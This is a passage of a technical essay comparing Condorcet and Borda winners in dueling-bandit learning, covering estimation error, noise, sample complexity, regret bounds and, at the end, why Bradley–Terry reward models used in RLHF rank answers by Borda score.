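If the learner runs 100 independent duels for each of the six pairs in the T-shirt contest, design c has a 0.54 probability of winning more than 50 against any given rival. It must do this against all three rivals to look like the Condorcet winner, which happens in 0.54³, or 16 per cent, of samples. Design b always beats d and e, so it looks like the Condorcet winner whenever it wins more than 50 duels against c, which happens in 38 per cent of samples. In the remaining 46 per cent, no design beats all the others.

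The Borda winner is much easier to find. On average, b wins 96 more duels than c, and the standard deviation of this difference is about 12, so the chance that c comes out ahead is less than one in a trillion.

With the three designs, c has only two rivals and wins a majority against each with probability 0.973, so it looks like the Condorcet winner about 95 per cent of the time. Its lead over b in total wins averages only 2, with a standard deviation of nearly 12, so the learner picks the right Borda winner 57 per cent of the time if a coin toss decides ties.

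More data helps slowly in the difficult cases. The table shows how often the sample gives the right winner:

| Duels per pair | T-shirts: Condorcet winner | T-shirts: Borda winner | Three designs: Condorcet winner | Three designs: Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | nearly 100% | 95% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 38% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 96% |

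Black's rule has the same problem. With 100 duels per pair in the T-shirt contest, it picks c when c looks like the Condorcet winner and b otherwise. It therefore picks b 84 per cent of the time, although it would pick c from the true matrix.

### When the same people judge every pair

These calculations assume that the duels are independent, as when a different customer judges each one. The results change if the learner instead asks 100 customers to each rank all four designs.

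In the polarised population described earlier, 51 per cent of customers rank c first and the rest rank it last, so c beats every rival whenever its supporters make up more than half of the sample. Because this single condition settles all of c's comparisons, c looks like the Condorcet winner in 54 per cent of samples instead of 16. Design b looks like the Condorcet winner in 38 per cent, as before, and the remaining 8 per cent are exact ties between b and c.

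The same correlation makes the Borda scores less precise. Each customer gives c either every possible point or none, so asking her about three pairs tells us no more about c's score than asking about one. The standard error of that score is 0.05 instead of 0.029. The gap between b and c is so large that the chance of picking c as the Borda winner is still below one in a million.

The three designs show a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank c first, 40 per cent rank it last, and 78 per cent of each group rank b above d. A sample of 100 complete rankings gives the right Condorcet winner 97 per cent of the time and the right Borda winner 55 per cent of the time. Anyone who estimates Borda scores from complete rankings should therefore calculate the standard error from the number of people, not from the number of pairwise comparisons their rankings contain.

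### What does a mistake cost?

Missing the true winner matters little if the option chosen instead is almost as good. If every estimated probability is within η of its true value, the option with the highest estimated Borda score has a true score within 2η of the best. Similarly, an option that wrongly looks like the Condorcet winner has an estimated probability above 1/2 of beating each rival, so its true probability of beating each one is above 1/2 − η.

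When the options are nearly tied, mistaking another option for either winner is therefore a small error by that winner's own measure. In the T-shirt contest, mistaking b for the Condorcet winner means choosing a design that loses to c by a margin of 0.01. With the three designs, mistaking b for the Borda winner means choosing a design whose Borda score is 0.01 below the highest.

But a mistake that is small by one measure can be large by the other. Design b may be only 0.01 behind c in Borda score, even though c beats it in 60 per cent of their duels. A learner looking for the Borda winner would choose b 43 per cent of the time and count this as only a small loss, because it measures loss by Borda score.

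For an example in the other direction, suppose b in the T-shirt table beats c with probability 0.51 instead of 0.49. Then b is the winner by both definitions, with a Borda score of 0.84 to c's 0.50. With 100 independent duels per pair, c still looks like the Condorcet winner 11 per cent of the time. A learner that then chooses c gets an option whose chance of beating b is only 0.01 below even, but whose chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent is 0.34 lower than b's.

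An almost even duel also does not mean that people value the two options almost equally, as the earlier utility cases showed. A designer who will accept a near-tie should therefore specify which quantity has to be close.

A sample may also have no Condorcet winner, as in 46 per cent of the T-shirt samples. A learner looking for one would then need more duels or another rule.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

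Some errors come from the way people answer, so observing more duels doesn't remove them. In the simplest case, people answer carelessly and a fixed share λ of all answers are coin tosses. This multiplies every margin by 1 − λ. No margin changes sign, and the Borda scores keep their order, so both winners stay the same. The learner needs about 1/(1 − λ)² times as many duels for the same reliability, or 1.56 times as many if a fifth of the answers are random.

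If people are more careless about some pairs than others, the Borda winner can change but the Condorcet winner can't. Answering by coin toss shrinks a pair's margin without reversing it, but this can be enough to change the order of the Borda scores. Suppose that, among the three designs, 30 per cent of the answers about c and d are coin tosses, perhaps because the two look alike on a small screen, and that people answer carefully about the other pairs. Then p(c,d) falls from 0.6 to 0.57 and c's Borda score falls to 0.585. Design b keeps its score of 0.59 and becomes the Borda winner, although c still beats both rivals.

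A consistent bias can affect the Condorcet winner more than the Borda winner. Suppose the T-shirt website always shows b to the left of c, and 4 per cent of customers click on the left-hand picture without looking. Design b then wins 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 = 51 per cent of these duels instead of 49 per cent, and becomes the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores of b and c change by less than 0.01. Showing the designs in random order would prevent this, because careless clicks would be equally likely to go to either design.

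Statisticians have developed methods that use only which option wins each pair more often. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) describes strong stochastic transitivity as often unrealistic. Its estimator assumes only that the options can be ranked so that each beats those below it. This assumption still holds when carelessness varies from pair to pair. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, also drop the assumption of an overall order.

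### How large must the margin or the gap be?

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, can be used to find a margin and a gap large enough for a chosen level of reliability. With K options and n independent duels per pair, the chance that the Condorcet winner fails to win a majority of its duels against a particular rival is at most exp(−2nm²), where m is its smallest margin. The chance that a particular rival's estimated Borda score equals or exceeds the Borda winner's is at most exp(−n(K−1)²g²/K), where g is the gap between the winner's true score and the runner-up's. Multiplying either bound by K−1 bounds the chance of such an error against any of the rivals.

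With 100 options and 100 duels per pair, this guarantees finding the Condorcet winner 95 per cent of the time if the smallest margin is at least 0.195, and the Borda winner 95 per cent of the time if the smallest Borda gap is at least 0.028. These conditions are sufficient, so smaller values may be enough. Averaging can still help a lot when there are many options, since the gap can be about a seventh of the margin.

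Shah and Wainwright prove that simply counting wins is close to the best possible way of finding the options with the highest Borda scores. They let the number of duels vary at random from pair to pair, with an average of n. The method names the right Borda winner, with a chance of error no higher than K^(−14), if the gap is at least

8√(log K / (Kn)).

They also show that no method can do much better. Suppose there are at least seven options and enough data that most options take part in some duel. If the gap can be as small as a seventh of √(log K / (Kn)), then for any method there is some preference matrix on which it errs at least one time in seven. This is true even if the learner knows that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under that model, the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner, so the limit applies to both targets.

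The two thresholds are far apart in practice, at 0.17 and 0.003 for 100 options and 100 duels per pair. The upper one is so high partly because it guarantees a chance of error below 10^(−28), which is much stricter than anyone needs. In the T-shirt contest, the gap of 0.24 (on a scale that divides by K) is well below the upper threshold of 0.47, yet counting wins practically never fails.

Shah and Wainwright use "robust" in a different sense from Jamieson and colleagues. They call counting wins robust because its guarantee doesn't depend on a model of how people choose. In their experiments, a rival method designed for the Bradley–Terry model performed poorly on data that didn't follow that model. This is a good reason to count wins when the target is the Borda winner, but it doesn't show that the Borda winner is the right target or that it is always easier to find than the Condorcet winner.

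*A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) shows that, under a "low-noise" condition more general than the Bradley–Terry model, ranking options by their estimated Borda scores converges to an order with the least possible disagreement with the pairwise preferences. Some such condition is necessary because, with enough data, the estimated Borda order becomes the true Borda order, which may not agree with the majority in each pair.

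*Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2015) shows that existing algorithms can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first when preferences contain cycles. It gives alternatives that provably rank it first, with bounds on the amount of data required. Ranking by Borda score can fail even without cycles, although the paper's summary of earlier work suggests that existing algorithms succeed in that case. The T-shirt matrix has no cycles, yet ranking by Borda score puts b above the Condorcet winner. A learner that uses Borda scores to look for the Condorcet winner can therefore become increasingly certain of the wrong answer as it collects data.

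### Random changes to votes

Another way to measure robustness is to change some of the votes at random and see how often the winner changes. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, simulated elections in which every ranking was equally likely. He then replaced each ballot, with a small probability, by a new random ranking. The table shows how often the winner changed:

| Rule | Three candidates, 1% replaced | Three candidates, 10% replaced | Four candidates, 1% replaced | Four candidates, 10% replaced |
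|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny–Young | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

The Kemeny–Young rule chooses the option at the top of the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. Both this rule and Copeland's pick the Condorcet winner if there is one, yet their results are very different. Much of Copeland's instability may come from ties. About 9 per cent of these three-candidate elections have a majority cycle, in which all three candidates tie under Copeland's rule. If a new random draw settles the tie each time, the winner changes in two thirds of the elections with a cycle, even when no votes change. That alone would account for about half of the 11.7 per cent.

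Kemeny–Young therefore gives a fairer comparison, and its result for three candidates differs from Borda's by only half a percentage point. That difference is too small to rely on, because Heilman's simulated figures for Borda and plurality also differ by about half a point in places, although he proves that those two rules are equally stable as the number of voters grows. With four candidates and 10 per cent of ballots replaced, Borda's advantage over Kemeny–Young is larger, at 1.8 points.

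Replacing one ballot in a hundred has such a large effect because random rankings produce very close elections. With N voters, one candidate's typical lead over another is on the order of √N votes, and the random replacements can overturn some of these leads. In a large electorate with fixed preferences, such as the T-shirt customers, the same replacement shrinks every margin by 1 per cent and changes neither winner. The simulations cover an extreme case, in which voters as a whole have no preference between the candidates.

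Heilman conjectures that when there are many voters, the Borda count is the most stable voting rule that gives every candidate an equal chance under random voting, gives each voter only a small influence, and never elects a Condorcet loser. Plurality is just as stable in the limit, but it can elect a Condorcet loser.

He also shows that the conjecture would follow from an older conjecture that plurality is the most stable rule when each voter names a single candidate. As the electorate grows, the Borda totals and the first-place counts behave like the same symmetric set of normal variables, and under both rules the candidate with the largest value wins, so if no rule is more stable than plurality, none is more stable than Borda.

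With three candidates and no exact ties, a Condorcet loser can exist only if a Condorcet winner also exists. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner therefore never elects a Condorcet loser, so the conjecture applies to any such rule that also treats candidates and voters as required. With more candidates, a separate condition must rule out electing a Condorcet loser. Heilman says he has no guess about which rule is most stable among those that always pick the Condorcet winner.

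So far, the proof covers only very noisy elections. Heilman (2023), in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at Most 1/10*, proved the three-candidate case when at least about 89 per cent of ballots are replaced. Heilman (2026), in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*, lowered this threshold to 60 per cent. Both papers prove the result for plurality, and Heilman's 2022 theorem extends it to Borda. The result is still unproven when only a few ballots change, and for most cases with four or more candidates.

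### Recovering a true ranking from noisy votes

The comparison looks different when the options have a true order and voters make mistakes about it. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) studies how many ballots a rule needs to recover the whole order. A voter judges each pair correctly with probability q, as in Young's argument, but in this model she starts again if her answers form a cycle.

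Any rule that follows the majorities whenever they form a complete order needs a number of ballots that grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and no rule can do better in general. Counting only first places needs exponentially many ballots, because voters hardly ever put the weakest options first, so those options are very hard to tell apart. For the Borda count, the proven upper bound is K² times the bound for majority rules.

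This doesn't prove that the Borda count needs so many more ballots. The proof allows for a single ballot that places two neighbouring options at opposite ends of the ranking. Voters in this model rarely misplace an option by that much, so the number needed is probably much lower.

The model also favours the Condorcet winner by ruling out close duels. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the better option in any pair wins by a margin of at least q − 1/2, regardless of the number of options. With q = 0.7, every margin is at least 0.2. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 65 ballots are enough to find the Condorcet winner among ten options 95 per cent of the time, and about 95 ballots are enough for a hundred options. In the T-shirt contest, where the margins are 0.01, even a thousand independent duels per pair usually fail to identify the Condorcet winner. Young's argument for the Borda count,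 by contrast, assumes that all the margins are small.

If mistakes are not random, no rule can guarantee the right winner. In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) consider four options and an even number of voters, half of whom report the true order while the other half swap the top two. On average, a ballot misorders only half a pair, but the ballots don't show which of the top two is better, and the two tie under both the Borda count and majority comparison. The paper also proves that one can always find a ranking whose distance from the truth is at most twice the average error of the ballots. But this distance counts mistakes anywhere in the ranking, so a ranking with only one pair wrong may still put the wrong option first.

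## How many comparisons does each target take, and what does learning cost along the way?

Which winner takes fewer duels to find depends on the problem. The number of duels depends on the Borda gaps for the Borda winner and on the pairwise margins for the Condorcet winner. Sometimes the margins between two losing options matter more than the Condorcet winner's own margins. If real users see the duels, the quality of the options shown during learning also matters.

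A fixed data set has the same number of duels for every pair. Here the learner picks each pair after seeing the earlier results, so it can drop weak options early and use its duels on the close ones. It stops when it can name the winner with at most a δ chance of error, for example 0.05. The number of duels this takes is its sample complexity.

### Finding the Borda winner with random opponents

The Borda reduction turns duels into an ordinary bandit problem, with one average reward per option:

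1. Choose an option i to test.
2. Draw its opponent at random, with the same chance for each of the other K−1 options.
3. Run the duel and record 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses.

On average, the recorded number equals s(i), the chance that i beats a random opponent. Option i therefore behaves like a slot machine that pays out with probability s(i), so any method for finding the best slot machine also finds the Borda winner.

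One such method is successive elimination. It tests every remaining option once per round and removes an option when its average falls further below another's than chance could explain. The error of an average over n tests shrinks like 1/√n, so an option with Borda gap g(i) drops out after a number of tests proportional to 1/g(i)². The total number of duels is roughly

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/g(i)², where the sum runs over every option except the winner,

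apart from a constant and some slowly growing factors. The sum is only 18 for the four T-shirt designs, whose gaps are 0.32, 0.47 and 0.53. For the three designs used earlier to compare estimation errors, where c leads b by only 0.01 in Borda score, it is about 10,000, nearly all of it due to b.

Jamieson and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without some further knowledge of the matrix. Their theorem covers methods that have an error probability of at most δ on every matrix, with δ no higher than 0.15. If there are at least four options and every probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8, such a method needs on average at least

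(1/90) × log(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1/g(i)² duels.

The proof changes the matrix slightly by raising a losing option i's chances against everyone except the leader by a little more than its Borda gap. This makes i the Borda winner, so a reliable method has to give a different answer. Only duels that involve i can reveal the change, and detecting a shift of that size takes about 1/g(i)² of them. The same holds for every losing option, which gives the sum.

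The constant, 1/90, is very small, and the theorem's conditions exclude the T-shirt table, where some probabilities are 0 or 1. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of comparisons needed grows, but not for planning the size of a test.

### When only a few opponents matter

Choosing opponents at random can waste many duels. Suppose that i beats j with probability 1/2 + ε, and that the two do equally well against everyone else. Their total scores differ by p(i,j) − p(j,i) = 2ε, so their Borda gap is 2ε/(K−1). With a hundred options and ε = 0.2, the gap is 0.004 and 1/g² is about 61,000. Yet i wins 70 per cent of its duels with j, so a few dozen duels between them would show that i usually beats j. With random opponents, the learner draws that duel on average only once in every 99 tests of i.

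Jamieson and colleagues show this with two matrices that have almost the same Borda gaps. In both, two leaders score about 3/4 and every other option scores about 1/2. In the first matrix, one leader does better than the other against a single opponent, by a fixed amount. In the second, one leader does very slightly better against every opponent. A learner that knows the whole first matrix except which option is which can find the better leader in on the order of K log K duels. It tests every option briefly, discards all but the two leaders, and duels both with each of the others until it finds the opponent that separates them. With the same knowledge of the second matrix, the learner needs on the order of K² duels, however it chooses them.

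A learner that does not know the matrix has no such shortcut. It needs on the order of K² duels even for the first one, because it can't rule out that many small differences elsewhere outweigh the large one. (Leaders that score 3/4 are outside the conditions of the theorem, but its proof still works for the comparison between the two leaders.)

Their algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS), gets around this by assuming that a few opponents account for most of the difference between the leader and any other option. In each round it draws one opponent at random and duels it with every option still in the running. It can then remove option j for either of two reasons:

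- The estimated Borda score of j is clearly below that of another remaining option. This is the ordinary test.
- Some remaining option i is clearly ahead of j in a partial count. The count includes their own duel and the k opponents against which their estimated results differ most.

For the first matrix, the second test reduces the number of duels from about K² to about K log K. In simulations with 10 to 80 options, the number grew as K log K with the test and as K² without it.

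On the two sets of search data, SECS with a small k needed as few as half the duels of the same algorithm without the second test. This reduction disappeared as k grew. SECS never returned the wrong option in 75 runs of each experiment. This is encouraging because the experiments used a much looser threshold than the theorem requires, so its guarantee did not apply.

The assumption can fail, though. Suppose i and j are evenly matched, and i does better than j by 0.3 against each of five other opponents but worse by 0.02 against each of ninety others. i's advantages total 1.5 and j's total 1.8, so j has the higher Borda score. With k = 5, SECS would count only the five large differences and remove j.

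### Settling for a near-best option

Often the learner has no need to separate two options that are almost tied. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, accept any option whose Borda score is within ε of the highest. They show that a number of duels proportional to

(K/ε²) × log(1/δ)

is enough for every preference matrix, and that this is the best possible rate. The cost grows only in proportion to K, and no pair of options can make it blow up. In the example with a hundred options, a tolerance of 0.05 replaces the 61,000 above with K/ε² = 40,000 for the whole field, and either leader is an acceptable answer.

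The same rate holds for a near-Condorcet winner, an option that no rival beats by a margin above ε, but for this result Falahatgar and colleagues assume strong stochastic transitivity. A simple version of their method keeps one option as champion and lets the others challenge it in turn. A challenger takes over if it is clearly better. If the two are nearly tied, the learner can keep either, so it never has to keep comparing them to find out which is better. Transitivity makes this safe because an option that beats the champion does at least as well as the champion against every option the champion has already beaten. If the preferences form a cycle, the new champion might lose badly to an option that has already been eliminated.

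The difference in duels between the two targets is larger when the learner wants to rank all the options. A near-correct ranking by Borda score takes on the order of K log K duels for any preference matrix. Ranking the options so that none loses to a lower-ranked one by more than ε can take on the order of K² duels, even under strong stochastic transitivity.

### Does the cost of finding a Condorcet winner grow with K²?

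In 2015, Jamieson and colleagues gave the number of duels required as a reason to prefer the Borda winner. The best bounds then known for finding a Condorcet winner among K options grew at least as fast as K², and they wrote as if this could not be avoided. That would make the search impractical with many options. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and if every margin is 0.1, each pair takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 duels to settle, or about 495,000 in total.

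But to confirm that c is the Condorcet winner, the learner needs to settle only the 99 pairs that include c, which takes about 9,900 comparisons by the same estimate. The hard part is finding c without first settling every pair.

Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, solve this with an algorithm called MidSearch. It keeps a list of candidates and a list of opponents, both of which contain every option at the start. To shorten the list of candidates, it does the following:

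1. For each opponent, estimate the chance that a middling candidate has of beating it.
2. Pick the opponent for which this chance is lowest, which is the toughest one.
3. Duel every candidate with that opponent and keep the better half.

It shortens the list of opponents in a similar way, by keeping the toughest half, and works on whichever list is longer.

The Condorcet winner c survives these cuts. A middling candidate has less than an even chance against c, and so also against the toughest opponent, which is at least as hard to beat as c by this measure. Since c has at least an even chance against every opponent, itself included, it is in the better half.

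The saving comes from the first step. Estimating how a middling candidate does takes a number of duels that doesn't depend on how many candidates there are, just as a pollster can estimate the median income of a country from a small sample. Each stage therefore costs an amount proportional to K, and there are only about 2 log₂K stages. With m(i) for c's margin over option i, the whole search takes roughly

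log(1/δ) × Σ 1/m(i)² duels,

apart from logarithmic factors. This has the same form as the Borda bound, with margins in place of Borda gaps, and it requires no assumption beyond the existence of a Condorcet winner. Earlier methods had reached this rate only by also assuming a full order of the options and more.

### Finding the winner by ruling out its rivals

The sum is large when the Condorcet winner wins narrowly. For the T-shirts, all three of c's margins are 0.01, so the sum is 30,000. Maiti and colleagues call their method near-optimal, but it is near-optimal only if the Condorcet winner is the strongest opponent of every other option, as it is under strong stochastic transitivity.

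If we know that a Condorcet winner exists, we can also identify it by elimination, showing that every other option loses to at least one opponent. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, show how many comparisons this can save.

Suppose c beats x, y and z with probability 0.51 each, while x beats y, y beats z and z beats x with probability 0.9. For c to win a majority against all three rivals in 95 per cent of samples, the learner would need about 34,000 duels. The learner can instead run 30 duels for each of the six pairs, 180 in total, and rule out any option that loses 22 or more of its 30 duels with some opponent. In at least 97 per cent of samples, this rules out x, y and z and leaves c.

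Karnin (2016), in *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems*, had already separated the search for a candidate from the check that it is the right one. He shows that when the allowed chance of error, δ, is extremely small, the whole task takes about as many comparisons as the check alone. For each rival i, the check takes about log(1/δ) comparisons divided by the square of the largest margin by which i loses to any other option. Saad and colleagues point out that his bound also includes a term for the search, which grows at least as fast as K², where K is the number of options. This term does not depend on δ, so it matters little when δ is tiny but a great deal when there are hundreds of options.

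Saad and colleagues reduce the search cost by not insisting on each rival's worst defeat. If s of the K options beat i by a margin of at least d, the learner has to try about K/s opponents before it meets one of them, at a cost of about 1/d² duels each. It then has to confirm the defeat. So for each rival there are two costs:

- about K/(s d²) duels to find an opponent that beats it clearly
- about log(1/δ)/d² duels to be sure of the result

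(For one rival, the hardest, the search cost is also multiplied by log(1/δ).)

Suppose one of a hundred options loses to one opponent by 0.4 and to about fifty others by at least 0.2. Finding the heaviest defeat takes about 625 duels, and confirming it takes 6 × log(1/δ). Finding one of the lighter defeats takes only about 50 duels, and confirming it takes 25 × log(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, so looking for a lighter defeat takes far fewer duels in total. Looking for the heaviest defeat is better only when δ is extremely small.

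Their algorithm makes this choice without knowing the matrix in advance, and it also tests the last remaining candidate directly, in case that takes fewer comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs is the smaller of the two, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can do much better on every matrix with the same winner and similar defeats, because a learner can't know in advance which opponents cause those defeats.

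For three small examples, we can compare the sums that set the cost of each approach. The last column uses each rival's worst defeat and leaves out the cost of finding it:

| | Borda winner, from the gaps | Condorcet winner, from its own margins | Condorcet winner, by ruling out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four T-shirts** | 18 | 30,000 | 10,008 |
| **Three designs** | 10,012 | 200 | 113 |
| **c and the cycle of x, y and z** | 16,875 | 30,000 | 19 |

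Ruling out rivals helps little with the T-shirts, because b loses only to c, and only by 0.01. Any learner looking for the Condorcet winner has to settle that close comparison. In the last row, c is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner, but its Borda gaps are only 0.013. Because of the cycle, finding the Borda winner takes about 900 times as many comparisons as finding the Condorcet winner. With the T-shirts, finding the Condorcet winner takes more than 500 times as many as finding the Borda winner.

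The route with fewer duels depends entirely on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists. In the example with the cycle, the learner never establishes that c beats any other option. If c beat z with probability 0.49 instead of 0.51, there would be no Condorcet winner, but the 180 duels would look much the same and the learner would still name c. To check the assumption, it would have to test c's narrow margins, which would require the 30,000 duels. Large fields of options often have no Condorcet winner, so the learner may save duels there only by assuming what it most needs to check.

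Saad and colleagues also tested their algorithm on simulated matrices in which most pairs were evenly matched but about 30 per cent were clearly unequal. With 64 options, it needed fewer duels than MidSearch. Karnin's method was competitive at that size, but the number of duels it needed grew much faster as the number of options rose from 100 to 900. All the matrices had the structure the new algorithm exploits, so we can't tell from these results how often real preferences have it.

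### Regret: what users lose while the learner learns

Sample complexity counts every duel equally, which suits a company that pays annotators a fixed price per comparison. But when a search engine learns from its own users, they get worse results whenever it tests a poor ranker. For this case, researchers measure regret, the total shortfall of the options the learner plays over T rounds.

In each round the learner plays two options, x and y. Once it has made up its mind, it can play the same option twice, which teaches it nothing but gives the user the option it thinks best. The two kinds of regret for a round are:

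- **Borda regret:** the Borda winner's score minus the average score of x and y
- **Condorcet regret:** the average of the Condorcet winner's margins over x and y

The T-shirt contest shows how differently they value the same choice:

| Designs played | Borda regret | Condorcet regret |
|---|---|---|
| b and b | 0 | 0.01 |
| c and c | 0.32 | 0 |
| b and c | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| d and e | 0.50 | 0.01 |

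Over a million rounds, a learner that always chooses b has a Condorcet regret of 10,000 and no Borda regret, while one that always chooses c has a Borda regret of 320,000 and no Condorcet regret. Condorcet regret is also the same for b and e, because c beats each by 0.01, even though every customer prefers b to e.

### Why Borda regret grows faster

When preferences can change from round to round, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee grows as K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for the Borda winner and √(KT) for the Condorcet winner, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With K = 10 options and T = 1,000,000 rounds, these expressions equal about 21,500 and 3,200. Regret is higher for the Borda winner because the learner may have to play bad options to find it, whereas it can look for the Condorcet winner by comparing two good options.

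Saha and colleagues prove the Borda rate with an example in which half the options are good and half are bad. Options in the same half are evenly matched, and a good option beats a bad one with probability 0.9, so the good ones score about 0.7 and the bad ones about 0.3. One good option beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε instead, which makes it the Borda winner. Its duels with other good options are still even, so the learner can find it only by playing good options against bad ones. Each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, which averages the two options' shortfalls, because the bad option scores about 0.4 less than the winner.

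It takes about 1/ε² of these duels to test each good option, so finding the winner costs about K/ε² in regret. If the learner gives up and settles on some other good option, it loses an amount proportional to ε in every round, or εT in all. The hardest ε for the learner makes these two costs equal:

K/ε² = εT, so ε = (K/T)^(1/3) and the regret is about K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

With ten options and a million rounds, ε is about 0.02.

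The same reasoning gives a lower regret for the Condorcet winner. Discovering that c beats i by a margin m also takes about 1/m² duels, but each adds only about m to the regret, because i is nearly as good as c by this measure. Testing K options therefore adds about K/m, and giving up adds about mT. The two are equal when m = √(K/T), which gives a regret of about √(KT).

In the example for the Borda winner, the preference matrix stays fixed and only the size of ε depends on T, so the high regret comes from having to score the options, not from having to track changing preferences. The same matrix is easy for a learner looking for the Condorcet winner. No option beats any of the good ones, so all of them have zero Condorcet regret, and the learner can settle on the first good option it finds.

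The figures of 21,500 and 3,200 measure shortfalls against different standards and rest on different assumptions, so a designer can't conclude from them that one target is about seven times easier to learn. The Borda result allows preferences to change in any way. The Condorcet result, as Akash and colleagues state it, requires the same option to have at least an even chance of beating each of the others in every round, so only the margins and the preferences among the other options can change.

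### Keeping score when preferences change

To reach the Borda rate, Saha and colleagues adapt EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm. In each round, their version draws both options from the same list of probabilities, q(1) to q(K). If the first option i beats the second option j, the algorithm adds 1/(K q(i) q(j)) to the total for i, and otherwise it adds nothing. Dividing by the probabilities corrects for drawing some pairs less often than others, so on average each total grows by the option's current score. Options with higher totals then get higher probabilities.

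The algorithm must keep a small share of its draws uniform, because otherwise the weak options would almost never appear and it could no longer score other options against them. With ten options (K) and a million rounds (T), this share is about 3 per cent. The expected regret is provably at most 6(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 171,000. The corresponding limit for the Condorcet winner is 4√(KT) + 1, or about 12,650. Both are worst-case guarantees, and the regret in practice may be much lower.

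The rate improves if one option's average Borda score so far is always at least g above every other's. The learner can then duel random pairs until one option is clearly ahead, and play that option from then on. Saha and colleagues show that this keeps the regret to about K/g², apart from a constant and a logarithm, and that no method can improve on K/g² in general. An ordinary bandit learner, which sees rewards directly, would have a regret of about K/g. With ten options and a gap of 0.1, K/g² is 1,000 and K/g is 100.

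In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can reduce regret by dropping weak options. Doing so saves little in the search for a Borda winner, because the learner still needs random opponents, and a random opponent has an average score however good the remaining candidates are. The exception is a choice between two options. Only one pairing is possible, and each duel adds g/2 to the regret, so the total is about 1/g.

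### When the learner doesn't know whether preferences will change

A designer rarely knows in advance whether users' tastes will stay the same. Akash and colleagues give two algorithms, one for the Borda winner and one for the Condorcet winner, that work whether or not tastes change. If the learner shows more than two options at once and sees only which one wins, the algorithms turn each round into a duel by filling the places with copies of two options. With six places, for instance, they show three copies of each. Some of the implied contests are between copies of the same option, which shrinks the margins but at most doubles the Condorcet regret.

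For the Condorcet winner, the paper uses an existing algorithm for duels, Versatile-DB, and inherits its guarantees. Regret grows as √(KT) when preferences change and as Σ log T/m(i) when they are fixed. The paper proves that neither rate can be improved by more than a constant factor.

The Borda algorithm, SA-MiDEX, is more complicated. It begins as if preferences were fixed:

1. It duels all the pairs in turn to get a first estimate of the whole matrix.
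2. It tests the remaining candidates against random opponents and drops those that are clearly behind.
3. All the while, it checks whether any pair's results have drifted from the first estimate. If so, it switches for good to a version of the EXP3 method.

If preferences change, the regret is at most of the order of K√(T log(KT)) + K^(1/3)T^(2/3)(log K)^(1/3). The second term is the familiar one, and it becomes the larger one as T grows. But with ten options and a million rounds, the first term is still larger, at about 40,000 compared with 28,000, ignoring constants.

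If preferences are fixed, the main part of the regret bound is Σ K log(KT)/g(i)². The paper's best lower bound is Σ log T/g(i)², which leaves a gap of a factor of K. A learner that knows preferences are fixed can avoid this factor by using the plain Borda reduction, because it needs on the order of log T/g(i)² duels to drop option i, and each duel adds at most 1 to the regret. Either the extra factor is needed to handle possible changes in preferences, or the proof is loose.

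The length of the first stage is a more practical obstacle. If there are a million rounds in total, Akash and colleagues' formula gives a first stage of about 22,000 rounds for ten options, or about 2% of the total. For a hundred options it gives about 2.6 million, so the rounds would run out before the algorithm dropped a single option. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that this stage dominates when there are many options or few rounds, and suggest that assuming some structure in the matrix could shorten it. The Condorcet algorithm has no such stage, but it relies on a Condorcet winner that stays the same throughout.

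## Which winner does a reward model trained on comparisons favour?

A standard reward model favours the Borda winner, but it may favour a different option if the data, the model or the training method changes.

Companies use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score, called its reward. The company then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

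The usual reward model is a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward r(i) is the hidden score of answer i. It predicts that i beats j with probability σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ is the logistic function. Training sets the rewards to make people's observed choices as likely as possible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score, even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear, that the data are unlimited and that the reward model can assign any reward to each answer.

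### Why rewards follow Borda scores

For a single pair, the average loss that training tries to reduce is

−p(i,j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(j,i) log σ(r(j) − r(i)).

A small increase in r(i) changes this loss at the rate σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(i,j), which is the predicted chance that i wins minus the true chance. At the best fit, no small change to r(i) reduces the total loss, so these differences must cancel out over all of i's opponents:

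Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ p(i,j), where both sums run over all j other than i.

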